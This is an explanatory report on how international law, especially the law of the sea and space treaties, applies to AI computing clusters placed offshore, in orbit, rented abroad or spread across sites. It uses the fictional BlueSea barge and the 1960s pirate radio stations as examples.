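# Governing AI Computing Clusters Outside National Jurisdiction

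## What "outside national jurisdiction" means for a computing cluster

Developers train the most capable AI models on computing clusters, groups of thousands of specialised chips that work together on one task. Almost every such cluster is on land in a single country, whose government can inspect it, tax it or order it shut down. People call a cluster "outside national jurisdiction" when no government seems able to do these things because the cluster floats on the high seas (the waters beyond every coastal state's zones), orbits the Earth or, more loosely, has its chips in one country and its users in another.

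The best-known plan for a computing cluster outside national jurisdiction is the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report the training of powerful models. The same day, a self-described research company called Del Complex announced on X that it would put barges in international waters, each with more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the standard hardware for AI training. DailyAI (2023) quoted the company's website, which offered the barges as places to train large models "free from regulatory oversight". Under the plan, each barge would also be a sovereign state with armed guards.

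No such barge exists. That same week Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* reported that Del Complex "is not a real AI company". Its website used the phrase "alternate reality corporation", showed garbled AI-generated pictures and sold clothing and digital collectibles. The project was traced to Sterling Crispin, whom RedLine's *Sterling Crispin* describes as a conceptual artist and software engineer. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* matched the images of the barge to photographs of a floating power plant that Siemens Energy had built for Santo Domingo. Crispin answered Vice's questions in character, then insisted in posts quoted by Data Center Dynamics that Del Complex was a legally recognised corporation and that he did not deal in satire. An artist can register a company whose products are fictional, so Del Complex may be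 a legal corporation without being a real AI company.

Much of the press mistook the barge for a real product, including TechRadar's *The First AI nation?*, TweakTown's *This AI platform floats in the ocean as 'sovereign nation state'* and Shacknews' *Del Complex wants to create a floating sovereign nation state*. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* described the scheme at length and concluded only near the end that the company probably was not real. *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises*, a legal analysis by McDonough Monroy (2023), also treated the company's claims as genuine. The analysis is still useful because a real barge would raise the same legal questions.

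### Training runs, clusters and why governments look at compute

A frontier model is one about as capable as the best that exist at the time, and a frontier training run is the computation that produces it. The model is a neural network, essentially a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the chips run batches of data through the network, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which equals the number of chips times the operations each chip actually performs per second times the length of the run in seconds.

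That total matters because it roughly predicts how well the resulting model will perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that the computing power ("compute") behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because a model's error falls smoothly as compute rises, although its performance on any particular task can improve suddenly or hardly at all.

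The chips in a cluster must combine their corrections to the weights after each training step, so they need very fast connections between them. They also need industrial amounts of electricity and cooling. A standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the figures Sastry and colleagues use, so BlueSea's 10,000 chips would have needed about 13 megawatts before cooling. (Data Center Dynamics put the figure at around 100 megawatts, which fits 10,000 eight-chip servers rather than 10,000 chips.) BlueSea would be small by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) estimates that a single site on the shore of Lake Ontario already hosts the equivalent of 130,000 H100s, 13 times BlueSea's 10,000, with 100 megawatts for the computing equipment.

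Governments that want to govern AI have few physical things they can control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is different in four ways. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills buildings and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. And very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

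The argument has known weak points. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds a data centre still does not know what its chips are computing. For clusters outside national jurisdiction, though, excludability needs the most care. Chips can be counted as easily on a barge as on land, but the power to cut off their user belongs to whoever holds them. A government shares in that power only if it has some authority over the holder, which depends on jurisdiction.

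### The grounds on which a state claims jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules for a person, place or thing and to enforce them. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007), an encyclopedia entry, sets out the grounds on which international law accepts a state's claim to jurisdiction. A state needs only one of these grounds, and several states can have valid claims over the same matter at once.

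States most often base jurisdiction on territory. A state has power over all people, property and activities on its land, in the belt of sea along its coast and in the airspace above both. Further out, in the exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles from the coast, it has only certain powers over certain activities.

The other traditional ground for jurisdiction is nationality, which lets a state regulate its citizens and companies wherever they are. A person's nationality is usually clear, but a company's is harder to determine. Some states look to where a company is incorporated, others to where it has its seat, and for some purposes a state may claim a company because the people who control it live there. A cluster's owner who incorporates in one country, runs the business from another and lives in a third could be answerable in all three.

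These grounds alone would leave gaps in jurisdiction over ships and spacecraft, which spend much of their time outside any state's territory and may carry people of many nationalities. Registration fills these gaps. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, called its flag state, and everyone and everything aboard comes under that state's jurisdiction. The same principle now applies to aircraft and to objects in space.

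Lastly, a state may act against conduct abroad that has effects on its territory. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that no rule of international law forbade the prosecution. Later treaties reversed the ruling for collisions, but the broader principle of jurisdiction based on effects survived. The American Law Institute's restatement of the law, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, recognises a state's power over conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory". Oxman notes that most of the controversy concerns economic effects, because business in one country can affect dozens of others.

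This ground gives a state only a weak claim over a training run in progress, because a model in training on a barge does nothing to anyone ashore. The claim becomes strong when someone sells the model in the regulating country or uses it to cause harm there, but by then the run is over. A government that wanted to stop the run itself might turn instead to the protective principle, which lets a state act against foreigners abroad who attack its own functions, for instance by counterfeiting its currency. Applying that principle to the training of a model would stretch it considerably.

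All of these grounds concern the power to make a rule, which is much broader than the power to enforce one. Oxman explains that a state cannot seize equipment or arrest someone in another country without that country's consent, even if it had a valid basis for making the rule. Suppose that US law forbids an American company to rent chips to a certain customer, and the company does so from a data centre in Brazil. American officials cannot enter the data centre to seize the chips without Brazil's consent, but they can fine the company, freeze its accounts or prosecute its managers when they return to the United States.

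The value of this indirect route depends on who runs the world's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, and 56% among projects with a reported AI purpose. The figures are rough because investment is a proxy for computing capacity, the data stop in 2024, and more than a third of the value had no identified operator. Still, they suggest that the US government has a legal claim over a great deal of hardware in other countries. The paper adds that such a claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between states and whether the company cooperates.

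### Three ways to slip from control

**Location.** The simplest way to put a cluster outside national jurisdiction is to place the chips where no state has territory, which is what Del Complex advertised. Training suits such sites better than most computing does, because a training run doesn't need to be near its eventual users. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026) calculate in *Computing at Sea* that a site 50 to 100 kilometres offshore adds at most about a millisecond to a signal's round trip.

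A computing cluster moved outside national jurisdiction is still subject to law. McDonough Monroy considers how the law might classify the BlueSea barge. If it can navigate, it is arguably a ship, and the state that registers it has jurisdiction. If it is an artificial island, jurisdiction goes to the state that deploys it. If no state stands behind it, it is stateless, so warships of any state may stop and inspect it, and it has no government to object on its behalf. The barge could not become a country of its own, because the law of the sea does not allow claims of sovereignty over the high seas. An owner who wants protection therefore has to register it with a state and accept that state's jurisdiction, but the government may not care what happens on board. McDonough Monroy remarks that Del Complex would do better to find a state sympathetic to its ethos than to declare independence.

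The owners and their suppliers stay on land in any case. A barge needs replacement chips, fuel, crew, a data link and somebody to pay the bills, and each of these involves a person or company within some state's reach. The same is true of data centres in orbit. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists SpaceX's proposal for a million data-centre satellites and Blue Origin's for 51,600. Both companies took their plans to the Federal Communications Commission, a US regulator, so they remain under US jurisdiction.

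A government might also hide a cluster of its own. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could evade a future AI agreement with undeclared facilities on the seabed, and says it is unclear whether these would be feasible at the scale of frontier training. The host state would have full jurisdiction over such a cluster, but other states could not see what it was doing there.

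**Rental.** A customer can also use chips over a network without moving them. Suppose a company in one country rents a cluster in another from a provider headquartered in a third. All three governments have some ground to claim jurisdiction, but they and the provider may each know too little about the arrangement. The host government sees a lawful data centre, the customer's government sees no chips, and the provider may know only the customer's company name and that its payment cleared. A rule about where chips may be shipped does not automatically cover someone who uses them remotely.

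**Dispersal.** A developer can spread one training run over many sites, none of them large enough to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They worried that sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a run that no single site could manage. They argued that anyone cheating on a ban on large runs would use this method, so monitors should track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret sites. Each site would be on some state's territory and fully subject to its law, but that jurisdiction would do little to control the run if the law applied only above a certain size and nobody added up the sites.

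A computing cluster is almost never literally outside any jurisdiction. A cluster at sea may be subject to a single government that does not object to it. A rented cluster can be subject to several governments, none of which knows who is using it, and a scattered one to governments that each see only part of it. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. For example, a navy that can board a stateless barge cannot use that power to stop a shell company with a cloud account.

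### Why anyone would want such a cluster

Del Complex said openly that its motive was to object to Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act, and it also mentioned tax advantages. This is the plainest statement of the motive that draws the headlines, although Del Complex was not going to build anything.

Export controls are a more practical reason. They require a government licence before listed goods, such as advanced chips, can go to certain places or users. A company that cannot lawfully import the chips can try to rent them where they already are, which does not require a barge. Copyright law might be another reason, though this is more speculative. Training means copying large quantities of text and images, and a developer who fears lawsuits might prefer to do the copying where courts would allow it. That would solve only part of the problem, because copyright owners could still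 sue over the finished model wherever the developer sold it.

The main reason people want to put data centres at sea or in orbit is a shortage of land, power, water and permits. Chin and colleagues point to Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres on land between 2019 and 2022 because its infrastructure could not support more. They also note that a large new site on land takes 18 to 36 months to build, while a crew can install a floating module of 20 server racks within weeks. This comparison favours the sea, since 20 racks are not a large site. Kshetri's *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* gives much the same reasons and adds that servers moved offshore still use electricity. The case for orbit also starts from electricity demand. Data centres in the United States alone may need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*.

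An operator with these motives does not object to regulation and has good reason to register, insure and license what it builds, so it is easier to govern than one trying to evade the law. Such an operator could build floating or orbital capacity for ordinary commercial reasons, and a customer with other motives could then rent it.

Permits for data centres have become harder to get in the United States. The New Republic's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* reports that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres (the largest kind) in July 2026, and that Texas announced a halt on 3 August, to last until regulators had audited existing data centres. The article suggests that the displaced projects will go to Latin America rather than the ocean, because land there is cheap and several new governments favour deregulation. Installed capacity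 in Mexico rose by 142% between 2024 and 2026, with Microsoft and Amazon among the investors. Those data centres are subject to Mexican law because they are in Mexico, and the American companies that run them remain subject to American law.

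## Treaty law on computers at sea and in orbit

Which state has jurisdiction over a data centre at sea depends on its distance from the coast and on whether it counts as a ship or an installation. In orbit, jurisdiction depends on which state registered the satellite. The treaties that decide this do not mention AI or data centres, so lawyers have to rely on rules about ships, oil rigs, radio transmitters and satellites.

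The main treaty for the sea is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), which a UN conference adopted after nine years of talks. It came into force in 1994, and the UN treaty register lists 172 parties.

### From the coast to the high seas

A state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, the water within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Foreign ships may pass through it as long as they keep moving and do nothing to harm the coastal state's peace or security. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, passage stops being "innocent" if the ship carries on "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage". A data centre at anchor is not in passage, and one that trained a model while crossing would arguably lose the right of passage too. A ship carrying switched-off chips has a stronger claim to passage, because the coastal state may not impose its own equipment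 standards on passing foreign ships unless they match international ones.

Further out, in the exclusive economic zone, the coastal state has limited powers, including the exclusive right under Article 60 to build, authorise and regulate artificial islands, as well as any installation that serves an economic purpose. Selling computing time is clearly an economic purpose. The right covers the installation's "operation and use", so a state that licensed a data centre on a platform 150 nautical miles off its coast could set conditions on what the chips compute. States disagree about whether Article 60 covers military installations, so a coastal state's authority over a foreign government's military computing platform would be less certain.

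The coastal state also has sovereign rights over energy production from water, currents and winds in this zone. This affects designs such as Panthalassa's floating machines, described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026). Each machine makes electricity from waves, runs AI on board and sends the results ashore by satellite. Panthalassa, a startup in Portland, Oregon, wants to put them in the deep ocean, hundreds of miles from any coast. If it put one in another country's exclusive economic zone, it would need that country's permission to generate electricity from the waves, even if the machine counted as a ship.

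Article 80 applies the same rules to installations on the continental shelf, the seabed that extends outward from a coast. The shelf continues beyond 200 nautical miles in some places, so a platform standing on it could be under the coastal state's control even though the surrounding water is high seas. McDonough Monroy notes that a floating platform avoids this problem because it is not built on the shelf. The text does not settle the status of a floating platform anchored to the shelf.

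Everything beyond these zones is high seas. Article 87 lists the freedoms that states have there, including navigation, laying cables and building artificial islands. The list is open-ended, so computing does not need to be named in it. The freedoms belong to states, however, and a private owner benefits from them through its link to a state. Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, except where treaties expressly provide otherwise.

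Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise this jurisdiction effectively. The state must keep a register, have surveyors inspect the ship, make sure that qualified officers are in charge and investigate serious accidents. None of these duties concerns what a ship's computers are calculating. Article 91 is also weak because it requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the link. Many registries accept foreign owners for a fee, and these flags of convenience are normal in shipping.

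An uncrewed data centre would strain the system further. Bouyayachen (2026), in *Is the Captain a Code?*, asks whether flag states can still control their ships effectively once algorithms make more of the decisions on board. The rule that each ship must have a master and officers assumes there is somebody to hold responsible, but the nearest responsible person for an uncrewed platform could be in an office on another continent.

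### Ship or installation

The convention does not define a ship. If the test is the ability to navigate, as McDonough Monroy suggests, Panthalassa's machines are ships, since they propel themselves and have no mooring. Marine Technology News' *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium’s 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026) describes the Singaporean shipbuilder's 30-megawatt design as a barge with no engine, moored to a jetty. That looks much more like an installation, although many engineless barges are on ship registers.

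The Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers, set up a working group in 2023 on floating units for renewable energy, which raise the same legal uncertainty as floating data centres. CMI is drafting a treaty to deal with gaps in the law for such units, accompanied by its *Annex to the draft Convention to Facilitate the Registration and Financing* (2025). The uncertainty also affects insurance. A floating data centre could resemble a vessel, an offshore installation, a floating structure or a hybrid, as the National Law Review points out, and existing insurance policies may not cover all of these.

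The classification decides which government an owner has to deal with:

| Where the data centre floats | If it is a ship | If it is an installation |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Coastal state, subject to innocent passage | Coastal state |
| Exclusive economic zone | Flag state, but the coastal state controls energy production and other resources | Coastal state |
| High seas | Flag state | Probably the state that registered or deployed it |

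The difference is greatest in the exclusive economic zone. A ship with diesel generators might stay there for six months to train a model. It would not be using the coastal state's resources, but it would hardly be navigating either. Article 59 covers activities that the convention does not assign to any state, and it provides only that states should resolve a conflict on the basis of equity and all relevant circumstances. The coastal state would probably argue that a vessel that stays in one place is an installation, which would give owners a good reason to fit a propulsion engine.

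The law of the high seas has fewer rules for installations than for ships. McDonough Monroy infers from the convention's articles on pollution that the deploying state has jurisdiction, but those articles mainly concern installations in a coastal state's own zones. Article 109, on illegal broadcasting, is better evidence. It lists the "State of registry of the installation" among the states that may prosecute, so the drafters evidently expected an installation on the high seas to have a state of registry. But the convention does not require owners to register installations, and the rules for stateless ships have no equivalent for installations.

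### When a foreign warship may board

A warship normally has no right to interfere with a ship of another flag on the high seas. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, explains this as a consequence of freedom of navigation, which would mean little if any navy could stop any ship. Article 110 makes a few exceptions. A warship may board a foreign ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect:

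- piracy;
- slave trading;
- unauthorised broadcasting, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over it;
- that the ship has no nationality; or
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship, whatever flag it shows.

States can agree on further grounds by treaty, and a flag state can always consent to a boarding.

Training an AI model is not on the list and does not fit any of the listed activities. Piracy requires violence, detention or plunder. Broadcasting comes closer, since it involves sending information from a ship to people on land. States included it because of the pirate radio ships of the 1960s, which shows that they can add an activity when it bothers them enough. But Article 109 covers only sound radio and television meant for the general public, so it does not apply to a platform that sends a finished model to one customer by satellite.

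One reason for the omission is that the convention dates from 1982. But its drafters also left out activities they knew about and considered harmful. They required states to make it a crime to damage an undersea cable deliberately, but gave foreign warships no right to board the ship responsible. Hunt (2025), an international disputes lawyer, explains that on the high seas only the flag state generally has jurisdiction over a ship that cuts a cable. Since even cutting a cable does not justify boarding, running calculations does not either.

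A warship that does have grounds to board must first send an officer to check the ship's papers, and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded, and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss. A boarding party that cut the power to a large cluster might interrupt a training run costing millions of dollars.

Coastal states also have a right of hot pursuit. If a platform operated illegally in a state's exclusive economic zone and then fled, that state's ships could follow it onto the high seas and arrest it there. They would have to begin the chase inside the zone, continue it without interruption and stop if the platform reached the territorial sea of its flag state or a third country.

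**Stateless platforms.** Under Article 92, other states may treat even a registered ship as stateless if it sails under two or more flags and switches between them for convenience.

The law is less clear about what a warship may do after boarding a stateless ship. Article 105 expressly allows any state to seize a pirate ship and arrest the people aboard, and Article 109 allows arrests and the seizure of equipment in broadcasting cases. The convention contains no such power for stateless ships. McDonough Monroy takes the broad view that all states may be allowed to enforce their laws against a stateless platform. Other lawyers think that the boarding state needs some further connection, such as the owner being one of its citizens. The boarding state would also need a domestic law that the platform had broken, or its officers would have no charge to bring even if they established that the cluster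 was stateless.

**Government platforms.** Warships and other ships used only for non-commercial government service have complete immunity on the high seas. If a government put a cluster on such a ship, no other state could lawfully board it, whatever the cluster was training. This protection is much stronger than any a private owner could get by avoiding governments.

### Could a platform be its own state?

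According to TechRadar, Del Complex, the fictional company behind the BlueSea barges, cited the Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Montevideo Convention of 1933 to support its claim that each barge would be a sovereign state. The Montevideo Convention is the usual source for the legal definition of a state.

The law of the sea is a poor basis for claiming that a platform is a state. Under Article 60(8) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, artificial islands and installations in the exclusive economic zone do not have the status of islands and have no territorial sea. Article 80 extends this rule to the continental shelf. Article 121 has much the same effect on the high seas, because it defines an island as a *naturally formed* area of land. These articles do not strictly forbid a platform from being a state, but it would have no waters of its own, so a foreign warship could lawfully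 stay right beside it.

The Montevideo criteria for statehood are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Technicians working in shifts are hardly a permanent population. Territory is a bigger problem, because Article 89 bans claims to the high seas, which leaves only the deck, and the deck can move. A company could perhaps organise something resembling a government, but it could not have relations with other states unless they cooperated. McDonough Monroy gives the example of Sealand, a wartime fort in the North Sea that no state has recognised since its occupiers declared independence.

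*Seasteads, land-grabs and international law* (Ranganathan, 2019) examines the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman and Peter Thiel founded in 2008 to promote settlements free from existing governments. The institute acknowledges that its settlements could not escape international law or the laws of their residents' home countries. Its first announced project was planned for the territorial waters of French Polynesia, on terms to be agreed with the government there. Ranganathan also notes that companies doing research on a seastead would still have to satisfy the rules of the countries where they sold the results. This would also apply to a company selling an AI model it had trained on a seastead.

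### The High Seas Treaty

The 2023 High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life beyond national jurisdiction, has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirement for a floating data centre is an environmental assessment. A party to the treaty must screen any planned activity under its jurisdiction or control that may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or whose effects are poorly understood. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harmful changes, the party must carry out a full environmental impact assessment, with public notice and consultation.

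The obvious effect of a data centre is heat. Chin and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt facility would release 85 to 90 megawatts of heat into the sea by discharging water 3–5°C warmer than its surroundings. They consider this negligible in the open ocean at current scales, but potentially serious in enclosed waters. On these figures, a single platform might pass the screening without a full assessment, but a group of fifty would be less likely to.

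The state with jurisdiction or control over a project decides whether to approve it, and other parties can register concerns but have no veto. The treaty may be more useful as a source of information. Parties have to publish their screening decisions, which would make it difficult for a law-abiding flag state to host a large private cluster in secret. The treaty does not regulate what the chips compute, and it exempts warships and, for these purposes, other government ships on non-commercial service.

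The treaty could also apply to data centres in orbit, because operators often bring old satellites down over remote parts of the ocean. Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) advises operators that plan to dispose of any part of a satellite in the high seas to allow for the treaty's impact assessment in their contracts.

### What binds the United States

The United States is not a party to the Convention on the Law of the Sea. However, the textbook chapter *Maritime Transit and the High Seas* notes that the country is still a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which contains the same basic rule of exclusive flag-state jurisdiction.

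Since 1983 the United States has also accepted the later convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. That year the United States also proclaimed its own exclusive economic zone and claimed jurisdiction over installations there with an economic purpose. Its main objection was to the convention's rules on deep-seabed mining, which hardly affect a floating data centre. Some American courts treat the convention more generally as evidence of custom, as a federal appeals court did in *Sarei v. Rio Tinto* in 2006, though scholars have questioned this.

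The 1958 list of grounds for boarding a foreign ship does not include statelessness, so the US Coast Guard relies on custom and American statutes when it boards a stateless vessel.

### Satellites and the "legal vacuum"

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of outer space, including orbits, whether by sovereignty, use or occupation. A satellite above France is therefore outside French territory and does not come under French law merely by passing overhead.

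Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction and control over a satellite to the state that has registered it. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' space activities as well as their own, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise the companies' activities. In practice, the appropriate state is usually the one where the operator is registered, as the Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers* explains.

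The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to enter a space object in a national register and inform the United Nations of its orbit and general function. Foley Hoag explains that one satellite can have several launching states, because the term includes a state that launches an object, one that procures the launch and one whose territory or facility the launch uses. These states must agree on which of them will register the satellite. If a satellite goes unregistered, as some do, the launching states are still liable for damage and the operator's own state must still supervise it.

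Satellite registration is harder to manipulate than a ship's flag in one respect. A shipowner can move a ship to the register of any state that will accept it, but only a launching state can register a satellite. Which states qualify depends on facts fixed at launch, so an operator looking for a lenient registry has to choose before then.

Several commentators nevertheless see a legal vacuum. In the JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma calls orbital servers "Legal Ghost Ships". He argues that a court on Earth cannot seize them, and that the state responsible for the satellite has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy laws. Loring's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) writes of a "governance vacuum" and describes a satellite that no auditor can visit and whose manufacturer, AI developer, launch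 company, registering state and operator are all in different places.

Moving a computer to sea or into orbit can complicate its legal position without putting it beyond the law, because many laws do not depend on where a computer is. Giannoni-Crystal (2026) shows in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* that the European Union's data protection law can apply to an orbital data centre if its operator has an establishment in the EU, offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour. It would arguably also apply if an EU country had registered the satellite. Foley Hoag notes that American law enforcement can demand data from US providers wherever they store it.

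Enforcement is difficult on the ground as well as in space. Giannoni-Crystal describes how the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend its chatbot service in 2025. DeepSeek, whose servers were on the ground but which had no presence in the EU, did not cooperate. The app disappeared from app stores, but the website stayed available. At least for now, an orbital operator is less able to resist than DeepSeek was, because it needs ground stations and customers, and usually has assets in some country that can fine it.

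In practice, the state behind an operator can have great influence over it. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that commercial satellite operators, under pressure from the US government, stopped selling images of the region during the conflict between the United States and Iran. The article uses this example to show how vulnerable other countries would be if they relied on foreign orbital data centres. The example is also a good reason to doubt that orbital computers are beyond the reach of governments.

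The better criticism is that national supervision is weak. The Disruptive Competition Project points out that US licensing covers launches, radio spectrum and remote sensing but has no specific rules for newer activities such as orbital data centres. In principle, the rules for data centres on the ground also apply in orbit, but many would be impractical there. The Project also warns that companies could choose a registry for its lenient regulation, as shipowners do. The United States would then comply with Article VI on paper while supervising very little, and a more permissive state might supervise even less.

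Loring is right that inspection is harder in orbit than at sea. Inspectors can board a ship with its flag state's consent, but nobody has a practical way to visit a server in low orbit. The Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit one another's stations on the Moon but has no such rule for satellites. A regulator would have to rely on records, remote tests or what the operator's engineers on the ground could show it.

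Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) proposes making the registering state's law the only one that governs data aboard a satellite until the data returns to Earth. Its author, Joseph Yaffe, is an executive of the space company Aetherflux, which would benefit from the certainty. Under the proposal, companies would know which rules to follow, but they would also gain much more from choosing a lenient registry.

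### Copyright, a law that depends on where training happens

The location of the computer can matter a great deal for copyright, unlike for data protection. Countries disagree about when the copying involved in training is legal. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, argues that the disagreement creates a loophole because a country's copyright law normally covers only copying that happens there. A developer can train a model where the copying is lawful and then sell it in countries where the same training would have been illegal. Copyright owners in those countries could then bring claims only over the finished model.

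Stability AI, a developer of image generators, used this defence when the picture agency Getty Images sued it in London, arguing that it had not trained its model in the United Kingdom. Getty dropped the training part of its claim during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that any of the training had happened there.

When a developer trains a model on the high seas, the flag state's law is the natural one to apply, but a copyright statute does not necessarily extend to ships. The British statute does, and it treats copying on a British ship like copying in the United Kingdom. If a flag state's statute stopped at its coast, no country's copyright law might cover the copying done in training. Orbit raises the same problem. US patent law has a provision for inventions used on American spacecraft, but US copyright law has no equivalent.

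A floating or orbital cluster comes closest to a legal vacuum in copyright law on copying works to train AI, but this gives developers little advantage. Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions for such copying, and a developer can use them from a data centre on land. Rättzén knew of no developer that had moved its training abroad for copyright reasons by 2024.

The European Union's AI Act also makes location matter less. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' right to opt out of data mining, wherever the model was trained. Rättzén reports that Brazil intends to do something similar, and worries that developers could face several conflicting laws for one act of copying. Still, a rule tied to the sale of a model is much harder to avoid by going to sea than a rule tied to its training.

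### One platform, three states

Suppose a self-propelled platform is on the high seas. State A has registered it, a company in state B owns it, and a company from state C has rented all its chips to train a frontier model. Who could stop the training run?

State A has the clearest legal power. It can forbid the training, send officers aboard or invite another country's navy to board the platform. If State A has no navy and little interest in AI, it may prefer to strike the platform off its register. This costs almost nothing and leaves the platform stateless until another country agrees to register it.

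State B cannot board the platform without A's consent, but it can order the owner to switch off the chips, and can fine the owner or freeze its accounts if it refuses. B has this power only as long as the owner has assets or other interests in B. The owner might sell the platform to a company outside B before the order arrives.

State C can forbid its company to carry out the run. This may be the most precise remedy, since the customer decides what the chips compute and the owner could keep renting them to others. However, C first has to find out about the run, and A's register lists the ship's particulars but need not list its customers.

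The three states might also disagree. If B ordered the owner to switch off the chips and A's courts ordered it to honour the rental contract, no rule in the law of the sea would determine which order the owner should obey. The owner would probably obey the state that could do it more damage. Control becomes harder still if the engineers work from a fourth country. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* examines this problem for uncrewed ships. The flag state has a duty to control the people operating its ship, but they are on another state's territory, where it cannot send its police.

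A worried state D with no connection to the platform has fewer options. It can report to A that A is not exercising proper control, and Article 94 obliges A to investigate. But A could then truthfully reply that the hull is sound and the officers are qualified. D would do better to use its power on land by refusing to let a data cable from the platform come ashore, forbidding its own companies to supply the platform, or restricting the finished model in its own market. If the platform drifted into D's exclusive economic zone and D could show that it was an installation, D would have exclusive jurisdiction over it.

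In orbit, A would be the state of registry. B would have a stronger role than at sea, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would probably oblige it to authorise and supervise the owner's activities. C's position would be much the same.

No court has yet ruled on a computing cluster at sea or in orbit. The treaties establish which states may act, but not whether a small flag state would stop a profitable customer or whether a judge would call a drifting, crewless machine a ship. The first ruling may come from a dispute unrelated to AI policy, such as one between an owner and insurers over the legal classification of a floating data centre wrecked in a storm.

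## Earlier attempts to operate beyond national law

Several governments have dealt with businesses that went to sea to avoid the law, though none has yet had to stop a computing cluster there. In the 1960s European governments tried to stop radio stations from broadcasting from ships and disused sea forts. In 2000 an internet company opened a "data haven" on one of those forts. In the 2020s hundreds of tankers have carried sanctioned oil under false flags or flags of convenience, and navies have begun to board them.

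### Offshore radio

In the early 1960s most European countries had a state broadcasting monopoly that carried no advertising and little pop music. Entrepreneurs saw a market, so they fitted transmitters to old ferries, lightships and minesweepers, anchored them just outside the territorial sea (then three nautical miles wide off Britain), and broadcast records and advertisements to people ashore. The first station appeared in 1958. *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting* (Robertson, 1982) counts as many as eleven off Britain and northern Europe in the mid-1960s. A survey commissioned by Radio Caroline, the best known of them, put the audience of Caroline and its rival Radio London at over eight million.

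The stations were breaking a 1959 rule of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, which prohibited broadcasting from ships and aircraft outside national territory. But the agency could not enforce the rule itself and had to leave that to the flag states. The rule also covered only floating or airborne objects, so it did not apply to a station standing on the seabed.

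A Dutch company took advantage of this gap and built REM Island, a platform on legs, off Noordwijk. According to offshoreradio.info's *rem eiland*, it stood 10 kilometres from the coast and officially began television broadcasts on 1 September 1964. Sixteen days later, the Dutch lower house voted 114 to 9 for a law against the station, which the Queen signed on 3 December, as offshoreradio.info's *42 jaar bleef het REM platform op zee bestaan* (2023) records. The law applied Dutch legislation to installations on the Dutch part of the continental shelf.

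No treaty clearly gave the Netherlands this power, so the government had to argue for it. As Robertson explains, it reasoned that under international law, no place at sea can be without legal authority, so a state may act outside its territory to protect a legal interest, such as control of its airwaves. If several states could claim this right, the government argued, the one nearest the platform would have priority. Today a coastal state could reach the same result more simply, through its exclusive right to regulate economic installations in its exclusive economic zone.

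REM Island's owners tried to escape national law by moving its ownership abroad on paper. According to AJ (2018), a radio blogger, they announced the sale of the television business to a British company and transferred the platform to a Panamanian one. Police still arrived by boat and helicopter on the morning of 17 December, and the radio station went off the air in the middle of a song. Television broadcasts had stopped three days earlier, which the enthusiasts' site Radio London attributes to worries about insurance. No other state protested. The raid came 107 days after the official opening.

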